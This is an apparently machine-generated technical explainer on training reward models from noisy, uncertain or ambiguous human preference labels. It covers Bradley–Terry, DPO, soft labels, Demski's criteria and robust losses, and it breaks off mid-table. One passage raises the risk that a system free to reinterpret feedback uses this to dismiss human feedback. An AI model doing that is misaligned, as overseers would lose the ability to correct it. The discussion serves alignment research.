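# Learning human values from feedback that is noisy, uncertain or open to reinterpretation

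## Why human feedback cannot be taken at face value

Methods for learning from human feedback train a machine learning system to infer what people want, so that a programmer doesn't have to write the goal down. Feedback includes anything a person does or says to teach the system, such as ratings, choices between two answers, corrections, demonstrations and comments. Developers turned to these methods because nobody can write an exact definition of a good summary or a considerate reply, though most people can recognise one.

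*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) divides the task of aligning an agent into two parts. The system first learns a reward function, a rule that scores how good each outcome or answer is. It then learns to behave in ways that score well. The paper explicitly assumes that a system can learn people's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks people find it easier to judge a result than to produce it. Unreliable feedback threatens the first assumption, because the system must infer what people want from feedback they may give while tired or hurried, or while thinking of something other than what the system takes them to mean.

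### From a choice to a number

Suppose a reviewer reads a long forum post and two summaries of it. She picks the better summary and sometimes adds a remark such as "this is weird". In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) gathered nearly 65,000 such choices and trained a summarizer on them. Choices have an advantage over scores because a rater may be confident which of two answers is better without knowing whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1, as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out.

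To get from choices to a reward function, the learner needs a human model, that is, an assumption about how a person with given values produces feedback. The usual one for comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards that express what the reviewer values, the model sets

P(she picks A) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ turns any difference in reward into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. The model therefore allows for error, since someone who values A one point above B will still pick B about 27% of the time.

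Training runs this reasoning backwards. A reward model, usually a language model with an extra output that yields a single number, scores both summaries. The margin is the score of the summary that the reviewer labelled better minus the score of the other. A loss function is the number that training tries to make small, and here it is the logistic loss:

loss = −log σ(margin).

The loss is 0.13 at a margin of 2, 0.69 at a margin of 0, and 2.13 at a margin of −2, where the reward model ranks the pair the opposite way from the reviewer. Training adjusts the reward model in small steps to lower the average loss, and each comparison pushes on its own margin with a strength of 1 − σ(margin), which is 0.12 at a margin of 2 and 0.88 at −2. Labels that contradict the reward model therefore have the largest effect. This helps when the reward model is wrong, but a mistaken label on an otherwise clear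 pair has the same large effect, so researchers have designed loss functions that tolerate wrong labels.

Mistakes also change the size of the reward differences the model learns. Suppose 95% of careful reviewers would pick A over B, which corresponds to a reward margin of 2.9. If one label in ten then flips at random, A wins only 86% of the recorded choices and the best-fitting margin drops to 1.8, so the model still ranks A above B but underestimates the difference.

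In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model writes summaries, the fitted reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model towards higher scores, with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, DPO, that needs no separate reward model. DPO treats the change in an answer's log-probability, relative to the starting model, as that answer's reward, and puts the difference between two answers' rewards directly into the logistic loss. Both methods assume that people choose between answers as the Bradley–Terry model describes.

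Training on human feedback also works despite imperfect labels. Stiennon and colleagues used it to train a summarizer with 1.3 billion parameters, which beat human-written summaries in 61% of comparisons. A model ten times its size, trained only to imitate such summaries, beat them in 43%.

### Four faults

Suppose the record shows that the reviewer chose B. She may have made a slip, such as skimming A or clicking the wrong button, in which case she would probably choose differently if she judged the pair again tomorrow. Or she may have a systematic bias, such as favouring longer summaries whatever is in them, in which case she would give the same answer again. If she wrote "this is weird" next to A, she could have meant that the summary is unusual or that it is bad, so the learner can misread her remark even though she made no mistake. A second reviewer may also disagree with her and honestly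 prefer A, and neither of them needs to be wrong.

The Bradley–Terry model allows for annotators' slips, provided they become rarer as the difference in reward grows, but it has no separate term for bias or disagreement. If annotators are biased towards longer answers, the model learns to give length a higher reward. It cannot distinguish two groups with firm, opposite views from one person with a weak preference, and it does not use any remarks annotators add. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of disagreement among annotators, similarly distinguishes random from systematic variation, on the ground that only systematic variation has a pattern to learn.

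Slips show up when one person judges the same thing twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and favoured the same answer in 68.0% of them. If slips are independent and equally likely in every judgment, a slip in about one in five judgments would produce that figure (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). Where participants had at first called one answer only slightly better, agreement fell to 58.6%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. The sample is small, and some participants may have changed their minds.

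Larger datasets also show people rating inconsistently. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched two collections of ratings on a 100-point scale for cases where one person had rated nearly the same item more than once. In PRISM, the two ratings were at least 15 points apart in 19.9% of 683 pairs. One annotator gave a chatbot's routine reply to "Hello" a 10, a 50 and a 100 at different times. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, the overall figure is 35.7%, but this includes pairs of requests that differ in harm. Among pairs with the same meaning, 29% of the ratings differed by more than 15 points. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some of these ratings express no preference at all. Someone who has to score a reply to a greeting has no preference to report and enters a number anyway, so the variation is not error around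 a true answer.

Asking reviewers to explain their choices is a weak safeguard against unreliable feedback. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose between chatbot answers and then, on some trials, showed them the answer they had rejected as if they had picked it. Participants failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps, and some wrote a confident justification of the answer they had rejected. They could not see the two answers side by side when this happened, so the result depends on memory as well as on how firm their preferences were.

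Systematic bias is harder to measure, because someone has to decide what the unbiased answer would have been. Correcting for length lowered the win rate of Stiennon and colleagues' summarizers against human-written summaries by about five points. Whether the raters' preference for longer summaries counts as a bias depends on the task instructions, since a longer summary can also cover more of the post. Flattery raises the same problem. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) compared preferred and rejected answers in three public datasets and found the preferred ones somewhat more validating on average. However, ties were common, and the largest gaps often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate. This supports a bias in particular contexts rather than a general preference for flattery.

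Inconsistent annotators' errors can lean in one direction, in which case adding more annotators does not cancel them out. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators rated requests about 13 points less harmful than the other half, and leaving out the highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. This does not show that the consistent half is right, because a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 will also look consistent.

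Ambiguity affects the questions reviewers are asked as well as the remarks they make. Stiennon and colleagues told their reviewers to weigh essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style, but said there were no hard and fast rules for trading these off. Ghafouri and colleagues note that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and another actionable. Asking the same annotator again does not reveal these differences, because each can apply their own reading consistently.

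### What agreement rates measure

Most published agreement figures compare different people, so they combine several faults in the feedback. In Stiennon and colleagues' study, labellers agreed with one another 72% of the time. The researchers agreed among themselves 73% of the time, and about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed. In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026), two human raters labelled the same 204 comparisons. Their agreement ranged from 55% on the pairs where an AI judge was least confident to 82% on those where it was most confident.

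Agreement rates reveal little about why people disagree. In the summarization data, a single labeller matched the researchers' choice 72% of the time, and the majority of three labellers matched it 77% of the time. If everyone, including the researchers, independently made mistakes 17% of the time, those rates would be 72% and 78%. But the rates would be the same if nobody made mistakes and 17% of people sincerely disagreed with the majority about each pair. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to have the same person judge a pair more than once, or examine people's reasons.

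*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined why reviewers disagree about which of two answers is better. Reviewers took opposite sides on 39% of the pairs in one dataset, MultiPref, and 24% in another, HelpSteer2. The researchers read samples of these pairs and traced more than 75% of the disagreements to things like length, complexity, or a request that could be read in two ways. Errors in the answers, which some reviewers miss or mind less than others, played a part in 14% of the MultiPref cases and 24% of the HelpSteer2 cases. The samples were small, and the researchers agreed only moderately on how to classify the disagreements. They could also have found a plausible reason for a disagreement that really came from a careless click. Still, the result is strong evidence against treating every dissenting label as noise.

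Estimates of "label noise", meaning errors that flip a label with some probability, need the same care. HH-RLHF is a widely used public dataset of comparisons between chatbot answers. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) cites earlier work that estimates its noise at above 25%. Wu's participants matched its recorded labels only 56.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimate its noise at 39% using Cleanlab, a program that flags labels at odds with a trained model's predictions. Their estimates across five datasets range from 1.4% to 48%. Cleanlab may flag a label because the annotator made a mistake, because the annotator has a minority preference, or because the trained model cannot judge the pair. Human feedback has no single error rate,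 and correcting for one requires an assumption about which of these problems is present.

### Demski's starting point

In *Learning Normativity*, a research agenda from 2020, the AI alignment theorist Abram Demski assumes that every kind of feedback, and anything else a system learns from, can be wrong. He asks how the system could still learn correct behaviour, which is roughly what people convey with the word "should".

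His main example is a child learning a language from speakers who make mistakes. Adults can usually tell a correct sentence from an incorrect one, but not always. They cannot state the whole grammar, and the rules they do know hold only in typical cases. Nearly every child learns the language anyway, and learns to tell correct usage from the teachers' errors. The child can learn a lot about correct usage from what people commonly say, what they correct and what rules they teach, but any of these can be wrong. A system that only imitated its teachers would copy their errors too.

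Jérémy, who reviewed the agenda in 2021 with Adam Shimi and Joe Collman, objected that language has no single correct usage to converge on. Journalists and fiction writers treat facts differently, and what makes writing compelling is not an extension of grammar. The objection weakens language as an example of a single ideal standard, but the learning problem remains, because a child still has to tell mistakes from accepted usage within each setting. The objection also adds the problem of disagreement, which Demski's criteria do not address directly.

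Demski argues that no type of feedback deserves complete trust, and concludes from this that no loss function does either. If a programmer cannot specify what people value, the system can learn it, but then the programmer must specify what counts as learning it correctly. The system could learn that too, but the programmer would then face the same problem one level higher. Each step gains something but leaves a new specification that could be wrong. Demski grants that a Bayesian learner, which revises probabilities as evidence comes in, does not need perfectly trustworthy data if it starts from the right prior, meaning its beliefs before any evidence. However, he notes that learning the prior from people is subject to the same imperfections.

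Letting the reviewer state how sure she is would help with the slips she suspects. It would not let the system discover that her judgments get worse just before lunch, or that by "weird" she usually means "unusual". For that, the system has to revise what her past feedback meant. Demski's list of criteria, in the version he gave in *Recursive Quantilizers II* in December 2020, therefore asks for more than tolerance of error:

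- No perfect feedback: the system can learn even though any one piece of data may be corrupt.
- Uncertain feedback: people can give feedback with less than full confidence, and the system still learns from it.
- Reinterpretable feedback: the system forms rich hypotheses about what feedback means, and uses them to spot corrupt feedback and to draw information from imperfect feedback.
- Robust listening: the system never reaches a state in which it wholly ignores human feedback.
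- Arbitrary reinterpretation: the system may revise the meaning of any feedback, using a rich model of what people mean.
- No perfect loss function: at no level does the design depend on one function that people would be happy to see optimized.
- Learning at all levels: the system learns values, how to learn values, how to learn that, and so on upwards.
- Between-level sharing: what it learns at one level carries over to the others, since people cannot teach infinitely many levels separately.
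- Process-level feedback: people can judge how the system reached an answer as well as the answer.
- Whole-process feedback: no part of the system that adapts its behaviour is exempt from such judgments.
- Learned generalization of process feedback: from judgments on particular ways of reasoning, the system learns which kinds of reasoning are good or bad.

In the discussion below the original agenda, Demski wrote that he thought each of his criteria could be achieved separately and that he was interested in having them work together. Robust listening and arbitrary reinterpretation, which he added afterwards, are the hardest pair to combine, because a system that is allowed to reinterpret any remark can also use reinterpretation to dismiss it.

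## Feedback given with a stated degree of confidence

To meet Demski's criterion of uncertain feedback, a system must be able to use a person's stated confidence. Suppose the reviewer compares two summaries and reports that she is 80% sure A is better. Recording a plain vote for A discards her stated confidence. For a strict Bayesian learner the loss is permanent, because it assigns probability 1 to whatever it observes, and no later evidence can lower that probability. Jeffrey updates, virtual evidence and soft labels all preserve her doubt, but they use the 80% differently.

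### Jeffrey updates and virtual evidence

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey introduced his rule in 1965 with the example of looking at something by candlelight. A Jeffrey update sets the system's belief to the stated probability. If the reviewer says 80%, the probability that A is better becomes 0.8, whatever it was before, and related beliefs follow. For any other claim H,

new P(H) = 0.8 × P(H | A is better) + 0.2 × P(H | B is better).

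Virtual evidence, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl proposed in 1988, has no target probability. The reviewer supplies only a likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more probable her impression would be if A were better than if B were. The system then multiplies:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

If a system starts with a probability of 0.5 for A, or odds of 1:1, virtual evidence of 4:1 for A raises the odds to 4:1. Further evidence of 9:1 against A brings them to 4:9, a probability of about 0.31, and the reverse order gives the same result. With Jeffrey updates, the last update determines the final probability, so updating to 0.8 and then to 0.1 ends at 0.1, while the reverse order ends at 0.8.

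The two rules can disagree sharply after a single report. *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind* (Jacobs, 2018) gives the example of a disease that 1% of people have and a test that comes out positive for 90% of the sick and 5% of the healthy. Someone reads the result in the dark and is 80% sure it is positive. The chance of disease is then 12% under Jeffrey's rule and 3% under Pearl's. Jeffrey's rule sets the probability of a positive result to 80%, while Pearl's treats the reading as 4:1 evidence, which raises that probability from about 6%, the share of all tests that come out positive, to only 20%.

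Jacobs suggests using Jeffrey's rule to correct a belief and Pearl's rule, also called virtual evidence, to improve one, but admits that this advice is vague. In *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators*, Munk, Mead and Wood (2023) base the choice on what the statement of uncertainty means. For example, a record might give the time a ball took to fall as 0.5 seconds, plus or minus 0.05. Jeffrey's rule applies if this describes where the real time probably lies, and virtual evidence applies if it describes how far a reading tends to be from the real time.

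A reviewer's "80% sure" has the same ambiguity. It could be her overall conclusion or only the strength of the evidence she found in the two texts. If the system already favours A for the reasons she noticed, multiplying its odds by her 4:1 counts those reasons twice. If it adopts her 80% as its own probability, as Jeffrey's rule does, it discards any information it had that she didn't. Munk and colleagues show that Jeffrey's rule can also contradict the system's own model. For a yes-or-no question, the probabilities the system expects to receive must average to its prior. A system that starts every pair at 0.5 and only receives 80% for the first answer has a wrong model of the pairs or of the reviewer.

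Order dependence can be removed by no longer treating the stated confidence as a target for the learner's own probability. In *Jeffrey Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg imagine a reader who gives a claim 40% and then meets a columnist who gives it 80%. Averaging the two yields 60%. They show that, under some neutral assumptions, the order of opinions stops mattering only if the reader instead multiplies her odds by the columnist's, which yields 73%. This is the same calculation as updating on virtual evidence of 4:1.

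Multiplication has a weakness too, because it assumes that each report is new evidence. If a reviewer says "4:1" twice about the same pair, the system's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.94, even if she was only repeating herself.

### Soft labels

Most reward models have no explicit belief to update, so developers put the stated probability into the loss function. If p is the probability that A is better and the margin is A's reward minus B's, the logistic loss becomes

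loss = −p log σ(margin) − (1 − p) log σ(−margin).

Training now pushes the margin up with a strength of p − σ(margin). With a hard label, p = 1, the push weakens as the margin grows but never reaches zero, so training on that pair alone would increase the margin without limit. With p = 0.8, the push reaches zero when σ(margin) = 0.8, at a margin of ln 4, or about 1.39. Above that, training reduces the margin.

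When one pair has two soft labels, the predicted probability with the lowest combined loss is their average, so labels of 0.8 and 0.1 give 0.45. The table compares the three methods on the same reports, with a starting probability of 0.5 and an exact fit to the soft labels.

| Method | 80% for A, then 90% for B | Reverse order | 80% for A, given twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffrey update | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
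| Virtual evidence | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.94 |
| Soft label | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.80 |

One reviewer's soft label of 0.8 has the same effect as ten votes split eight to two, so training does not distinguish hesitation from disagreement. Label smoothing is a cruder method that gives every label in a dataset the same softness. With labels of 0.9, for example, training stops widening each margin at ln 9, about 2.2. Smoothing limits overconfidence, and a variant corrects for a known rate of flipped labels, but neither method accounts for which labels the reviewer doubted.

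### Experiments with graded labels

Datasets rarely record confidence as a percentage, and more often record grades such as "slightly better" and "much better", which measure the strength of a preference. A reviewer can be certain that A is slightly better, but the Bradley–Terry model cannot represent this, because in that model a small difference in reward means a nearly even choice. There is still some evidence that grades track reliability, because participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* were less consistent where they had called an answer only slightly better.

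Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, propose defining the grades numerically in the instructions, so that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the answer. Their theory assumes that the average of annotators' labels matches the true share of people who prefer it. Under that assumption, finer grades reduce the random variation in the loss without changing its expected value.

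To test this, they took a dataset of about 80,000 comparisons and had a large reward model produce labels at four levels of detail. They trained two small reward models on each version, repeating each run five times. On RewardBench, a standard test of whether a reward model picks the better answer, the model built on Llama scored 76.7% with two-way labels, 80.2% with a third option for ties, 81.0% with five grades and 81.9% with exact probabilities. The model built on Gemma rose from 82.4% to 87.0%. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the gains were well under one point. The simulated labels satisfied the averaging assumption by design, so the experiment gives little evidence about whether people's labels do.

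In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), three to five human annotators graded each pair on a six-step scale with no option for a tie. Their raw agreement was moderate, at 0.489 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The researchers then trained a 70-billion-parameter model with each of three losses. The ordinary logistic loss, which ignores the grades, and a loss that requires a larger margin for stronger preferences both scored 91.5% on RewardBench. A third, which multiplies a pair's loss by 1, 2 or 3 according to the grade, scored 92.7%. The gain is modest, and the comparison leaves out the cases where uncertainty matters most, because the team had already removed the 22% of pairs whose average grade rounded to zero. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) kept the multiplied loss.

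All these schemes need someone to choose the numbers. One published soft-label scheme assigns 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 to four grades, which amounts to decreeing that the margins should stop at 2.9, 1.7, 1.1 and 0.6. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, object that no model of how people assign grades supports such choices. They learn the boundaries between grades from the data, together with the rewards, by a method called ordinal regression:

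P(grade is k or lower) = σ(boundary above k − margin).

If the learned boundaries put "slightly better" between margins of 0.5 and 1.5, a pair with a margin of 1 has about a 24% chance of receiving that grade. The models predicted held-out grades to within one level about 85% of the time, and matched or beat the hand-tuned losses on several benchmarks. This is a small step towards learning what annotators mean by their grades, but the method uses the same boundaries for every annotator.

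Fitting stated probabilities closely does not always produce better answers. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) compared ordinary DPO with a soft-label version that fits probabilities from an AI rater. On a task of writing everyday plans, ordinary DPO beat GPT-4's plans 66% of the time, while the soft-label version beat them 36% of the time, even though it was the best on average at predicting which of two plans the rater preferred. According to the paper, a language model writes its most probable answer, and an accurate fit to the preferences can leave a mediocre but common answer as the most probable one.

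Its alternative multiplies the margin inside the loss by 2p − 1. A pair with p = 0.5 then has no effect and a pair with p = 0.8 has a reduced one, but the loss sets no limit on the margin. This version won 72% of the time. The same AI rater supplied the labels and judged the results, which may have inflated all three figures. Still, this result and the one from HelpSteer2 both support weighting comparisons by confidence.

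### Whether stated confidence can be trusted

Someone's confidence is calibrated if about 80% of the judgments they mark as 80% sure are right. Preferences often have no answer key, so researchers usually check confidence against other people's choices. In *PADMÉ* (2026), three annotators marked each of their choices as a guess, a leaning or certain. Their agreement, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.545 on the 41 pairs where all three were certain and 0.270 on the other 109. Confidence therefore helped predict agreement, but the annotators still disagreed fairly often when all three were certain.

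*Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) found a smaller difference in confidence when people judged which of two images was more negative. Evaluators who sided with the majority rated their confidence at 4.18 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.86 for those who dissented. A soft label based on these ratings would treat the two groups almost alike, which is appropriate if the dissenters sincerely saw the images differently but not if they made mistakes.

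Low confidence can also reflect a hard trade-off. In *CMI-RewardBench* (2026), annotators compared pieces of music on quality and on how well they followed instructions. Their average confidence in the quality judgment was 3.73 when the same piece won on both criteria and 3.31 when different pieces won. An annotator may understand both pieces well but find it hard to weigh the two criteria, so her lower confidence doesn't necessarily mean she is more likely to be wrong.

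AI systems now supply many labels, but their stated confidence can be uninformative. In *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026), three companies' models graded 153 assignments and rated their own confidence from 0 to 100. Each model's ratings stayed close to its own average, and the three averages were 60, 77 and 88. For two of the models, higher confidence went with slightly larger errors. However, *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) found a small model's confidence useful for choosing training labels. A larger model trained on the 30% of labels where the small model was most confident reached an accuracy of 70.0%, compared with 66.7% using all the small model's labels and 65.7% using human labels. An AI rater's confidence therefore needs checking for each model and task.

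Training can improve calibration. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) trained AI raters with proper scoring rules, which give a rater the best expected score when it reports its real probability. Under the Brier rule, the penalty is the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome. If 70% of people prefer A, a rater that reports 0.7 has an expected penalty of 0.21, and one that reports 1.0 has an expected penalty of 0.30. Scoring requires outcomes to compare the reports with, and in this study most of them came from another AI model. The training calibrates a rater to whichever judgments the developers choose as the reference, including any bias those judges share.

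A learner can also infer how uncertain a trainer is without asking. *Learning Behaviors with Uncertain Human Feedback* (He, Chen and An, 2020) assumes that praise becomes less likely the further an action is from the one the trainer prefers, and uses the trainer's past feedback to estimate how quickly the likelihood drops. This method doesn't require trainers to know how reliable they are, but it does need a model of how they give feedback.

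### Demski's verdict

In *Learning Normativity*, Demski treats all three methods as partial progress. A Jeffrey update lets a person label an image as 90% likely to be a cat and 9% likely to be a dog, and the system can still decide later, given enough contrary evidence, that the person was wrong. He worries that people must then be confident that the probabilities themselves are correct, and expects this to be a big problem in practice. He considers virtual evidence one step better because a person gives only the direction and strength of the evidence and doesn't have to work out the final probability. But the studies of calibration suggest that people can also get the strength wrong.

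He concludes that these methods capture weak feedback but miss reinterpretable feedback. In the earlier example, the system received reports of 4:1 for A and 9:1 against, and ended at a probability of 0.31. If it later learns that the first report came just before lunch, when this reviewer's "4:1" should count as only 1.5:1, the right probability is 0.14. The rule for multiplying odds is not enough to make this correction, because the system must also have kept a record of who said what and when, and be able to learn how the reviewer's reports relate to the truth.

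A confidence figure also helps only if the system knows which claim the feedback is about. For example, the reviewer might write "weird" beside a summary to mean "unusual", when the programmer has entered that word as 4:1 evidence that the summary is bad. Changing the ratio to 2:1 would weaken the system's mistaken inference, but the word would still count as evidence for the wrong claim.

In Demski's other example, people label thousands of foods as fruit or vegetable, and the system later concludes that the distinction is useful in neither botany nor cooking. Soft labels could record that people were 70% sure a tomato was a fruit, but the system couldn't work out from them what the labellers had noticed about tomatoes. Demski wants the system to keep that information when it abandons the category.

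## Loss functions that tolerate wrong labels, and what they give up

A reviewer who clicks the wrong button without noticing can't mark that label as uncertain. Several research groups have therefore designed loss functions meant to work when some labels are wrong and nobody knows which. Most of these functions assume uniform noise, where every label has the same probability e, below one half, of being flipped, regardless of the two answers being compared.

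Write z for the margin and ℓ(z) for the loss at that margin. The logistic loss satisfies ℓ(−z) = ℓ(z) + z. If the better answer leads by z, the average loss under uniform flips is therefore

(1 − e) ℓ(z) + e ℓ(−z) = ℓ(z) + ez.

The extra term ez penalises large margins, so training produces margins that are too small. This is why flipping one label in ten reduced the best-fitting margin from 2.9 to 1.8 in the earlier example.

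### Correcting for a known flip rate

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, remove this distortion with a loss L whose average over the flips equals the clean loss:

(1 − e) L(z) + e L(−z) = ℓ(z).

The same equation holds with −z in place of z, and solving the two together gives

L(z) = [(1 − e) ℓ(z) − e ℓ(−z)] / (1 − 2e).

Suppose e is 0.2 and the model favours the better answer by a margin of 2. The corrected loss is −0.54 on a correct label and 2.79 on a flipped one. Averaged over four correct labels and one flipped label, it is 0.127, the same as the ordinary loss on a correct label. The correction also restores the strength of preference. In the earlier example, careful reviewers chose A 95% of the time and flips reduced this to 86%. With e set to 0.1, the corrected loss is lowest where σ(z) = (0.86 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.95, which gives the original margin of 2.9.

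The negative loss on a correct label points to a weakness. Substituting ℓ(−z) = ℓ(z) + z gives

L(z) = ℓ(z) − [e / (1 − 2e)] z,

or ℓ(z) − z/3 when e is 0.2. This is about −3.3 at a margin of 10 and −10 at a margin of 30, and it has no lower bound. With unlimited labels that does no harm, because the flipped labels on similar pairs push the other way. But most datasets have one label per pair, and a large model can memorise them. It can then keep lowering its loss by widening the margin on every recorded label, including the wrong ones. The error bound that Chowdhury and colleagues prove avoids this by assuming a limit on the size of the model's parameters.

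The correction also needs more data. Chowdhury and colleagues estimate that it takes about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels as training on clean data, where e is the flip rate. That is 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 20% and 25 times as many at 40%.

The correction also requires knowing e, and published estimates for a single dataset, HH-RLHF, range from about 25% to 39%. Using the higher figure instead of the lower one more than triples the correction term. Overestimating e can cause training to widen the margin without limit. If the true rate in the example is 10% and the developer assumes 20%, the loss is lowest where σ(z) = (0.86 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 1.1, which no margin can satisfy because σ(z) cannot exceed 1.

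In their main experiment, Chowdhury and colleagues had a small language model continue the openings of film reviews, and used a sentiment classifier as the true reward. They flipped the labels on 40% of 10,000 comparisons. After 1,000 training steps, the average reward was 0.99 with robust DPO, 0.88 with ordinary DPO and 0.83 with label smoothing. The task was favourable because they had removed pairs with nearly equal rewards.

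*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) reports a simulation in which the true reward was a weighted sum of features, so the learned weights could be compared with the true ones. With 10% to 40% of labels flipped at random, robust DPO reduced the average relative error in the weights from 0.63 to 0.41. However, the angle between the learned and true weights was 0.383 radians with both robust and ordinary DPO. The correction improved the size of the rewards but not their direction, so robust DPO ranked answers about as well as ordinary DPO did.

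A flip rate e can also be built into the human model, which then gives a label the probability (1 − e)σ(z) + eσ(−z). *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives a loss equal to the negative logarithm of this probability, up to a constant. If e is 0.2, the predicted probability of any label is at least 20%, so no single label can dominate training.

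Wang and colleagues also prove that their loss still has the right solution if the assumed flip rate is too high, but their proof assumes that one answer in each pair is certainly preferred. In the running example, an assumed rate of 20% caps the predicted share for A at 80%. The recorded share is 86%, so the closest fit is an infinite margin between A and B. The model still ranks the two answers correctly, but it no longer learns that one careful reviewer in twenty would choose B.

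### Symmetric losses

A loss is symmetric if ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) equals the same constant K at every margin. One example is the sigmoid loss, ℓ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(−z))) = σ(−z), for which K is 1. Replacing ℓ(−z) with K − ℓ(z) in the average loss under uniform flips gives

(1 − e) ℓ(z) + e (K − ℓ(z)) = (1 − 2e) ℓ(z) + eK.

Averaged over all pairs, the noisy loss is the clean loss multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. The reward model with the lower loss on clean labels therefore also has the lower expected loss on noisy ones, and the developer doesn't need to know the flip rate.

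The logistic loss is not symmetric, so it can favor a worse ranking when some labels are wrong. Suppose reward model X ranks ten pairs correctly, each with a margin of 3. Reward model Y ranks nine correctly with a margin of 1 and the tenth incorrectly with a margin of 0.5. With a fifth of the labels flipped, the average logistic loss is 0.65 for X and 0.55 for Y, which favors Y. The average sigmoid loss, which is symmetric, is 0.23 for X and 0.38 for Y, which favors X. Shrinking all of X's margins would bring its logistic loss below Y's. A model that could set each margin separately would learn the right order with either loss, but symmetric losses have an advantage when the model can't do this.

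In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used this property to build SymPO, a version of DPO with a symmetric loss. A loss is classification-calibrated if minimising it picks the more probable label for each pair, and all the common symmetric losses are. Nishimori and colleagues prove that such a loss yields a rank-preserving reward, one that puts every two answers in the same order as the true reward. They then prove that this ordering is enough for training to raise a language model's expected true reward above that of the starting model.

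These results assume that the data is unlimited and covers every pair of answers, and that people choose the truly better answer more than half the time. They guarantee an improvement on the starting model, but the improved model may still be much worse than the best one available.

Label flips can be more likely in one direction than the other. A reviewer who tends to click the first answer, for example, makes more errors when the second is better. Swapping the two answers also swaps the label, so a developer can shuffle the order to turn her bias into uniform noise at the average rate. This works if an answer's position is unrelated to its content. Nishimori and colleagues also mention annotators who always favour GPT-4's answers over GPT-3's, and acknowledge that their analysis leaves out noise that depends on the particular pair. The GPT-4 case is harder because a model can learn to treat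 GPT-4's style as quality.

The first test of the losses used 10,000 pairs of handwritten digits, where the larger digit had the higher reward. The table gives each reward model's accuracy on new pairs.

| Loss | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 89.8% | 73.9% | 58.3% |
| Sigmoid | 91.2% | 85.6% | 68.8% |
| Ramp | 92.2% | 86.8% | 70.8% |
| Unhinged | 77.7% | 74.0% | 61.6% |

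The ramp loss is a symmetric loss that is flat at both ends and falls in a straight line between them, and the unhinged loss is the straight line 1 − z. The sigmoid and ramp losses did much better than the logistic loss on noisy labels and did no worse on clean ones.

The gains were smaller for language models. The team trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 20,000 comparisons from each of two datasets, and an AI judge compared its answers with reference answers. On UltraFeedback, the sigmoid loss won 63.3% of the time with no added flips and 60.7% with 40% flipped, while ordinary DPO fell from 60.3% to 55.5%. On HH-RLHF, the sigmoid loss fell from 85.8% to 82.1% and DPO from 84.5% to 79.6%. On both datasets, more than half of the sigmoid loss's lead over DPO at 40% was already present without added flips. That initial lead could come from errors already in the data or from some benefit of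 the sigmoid loss unrelated to errors. Robust DPO was given the true flip rate but stayed within about half a point of ordinary DPO throughout.

Nishimori and colleagues also tested the loss from ROPO, an earlier method that mixes the logistic and sigmoid losses and filters out suspicious pairs. Without the filtering, training with this loss gave a 58.4% win rate on UltraFeedback when 40% of the labels were flipped, between the win rates for ordinary DPO and the sigmoid loss.

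### Redescending losses

Statisticians measure a data point's influence by how far a small amount of such data would move the fitted parameters. As a wrong label contradicts the model more strongly, its influence grows under the logistic loss but falls back to zero under what is called a redescending loss.

Hölder-DPO, from Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, has this property. Ordinary DPO fits the model to the recorded choices by minimising a measure of mismatch called the KL divergence, which is very sensitive to outliers. Hölder-DPO replaces it with one that multiplies each label's influence by a power of the probability the model gives that label. The loss used in training is

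ℓ(z) = γσ(z)^(1+γ) − (1 + γ)σ(z)^γ,

where a larger γ discounts unlikely labels more heavily. Differentiating gives a push of γ(1 + γ)σ(z)^γ(1 − σ(z))². The next table compares the push from one label under several losses, with e at 0.2 where a loss needs it and γ at its default of 2.

| Loss | Margin 2 | Margin 0 | Margin −2 | Margin −5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
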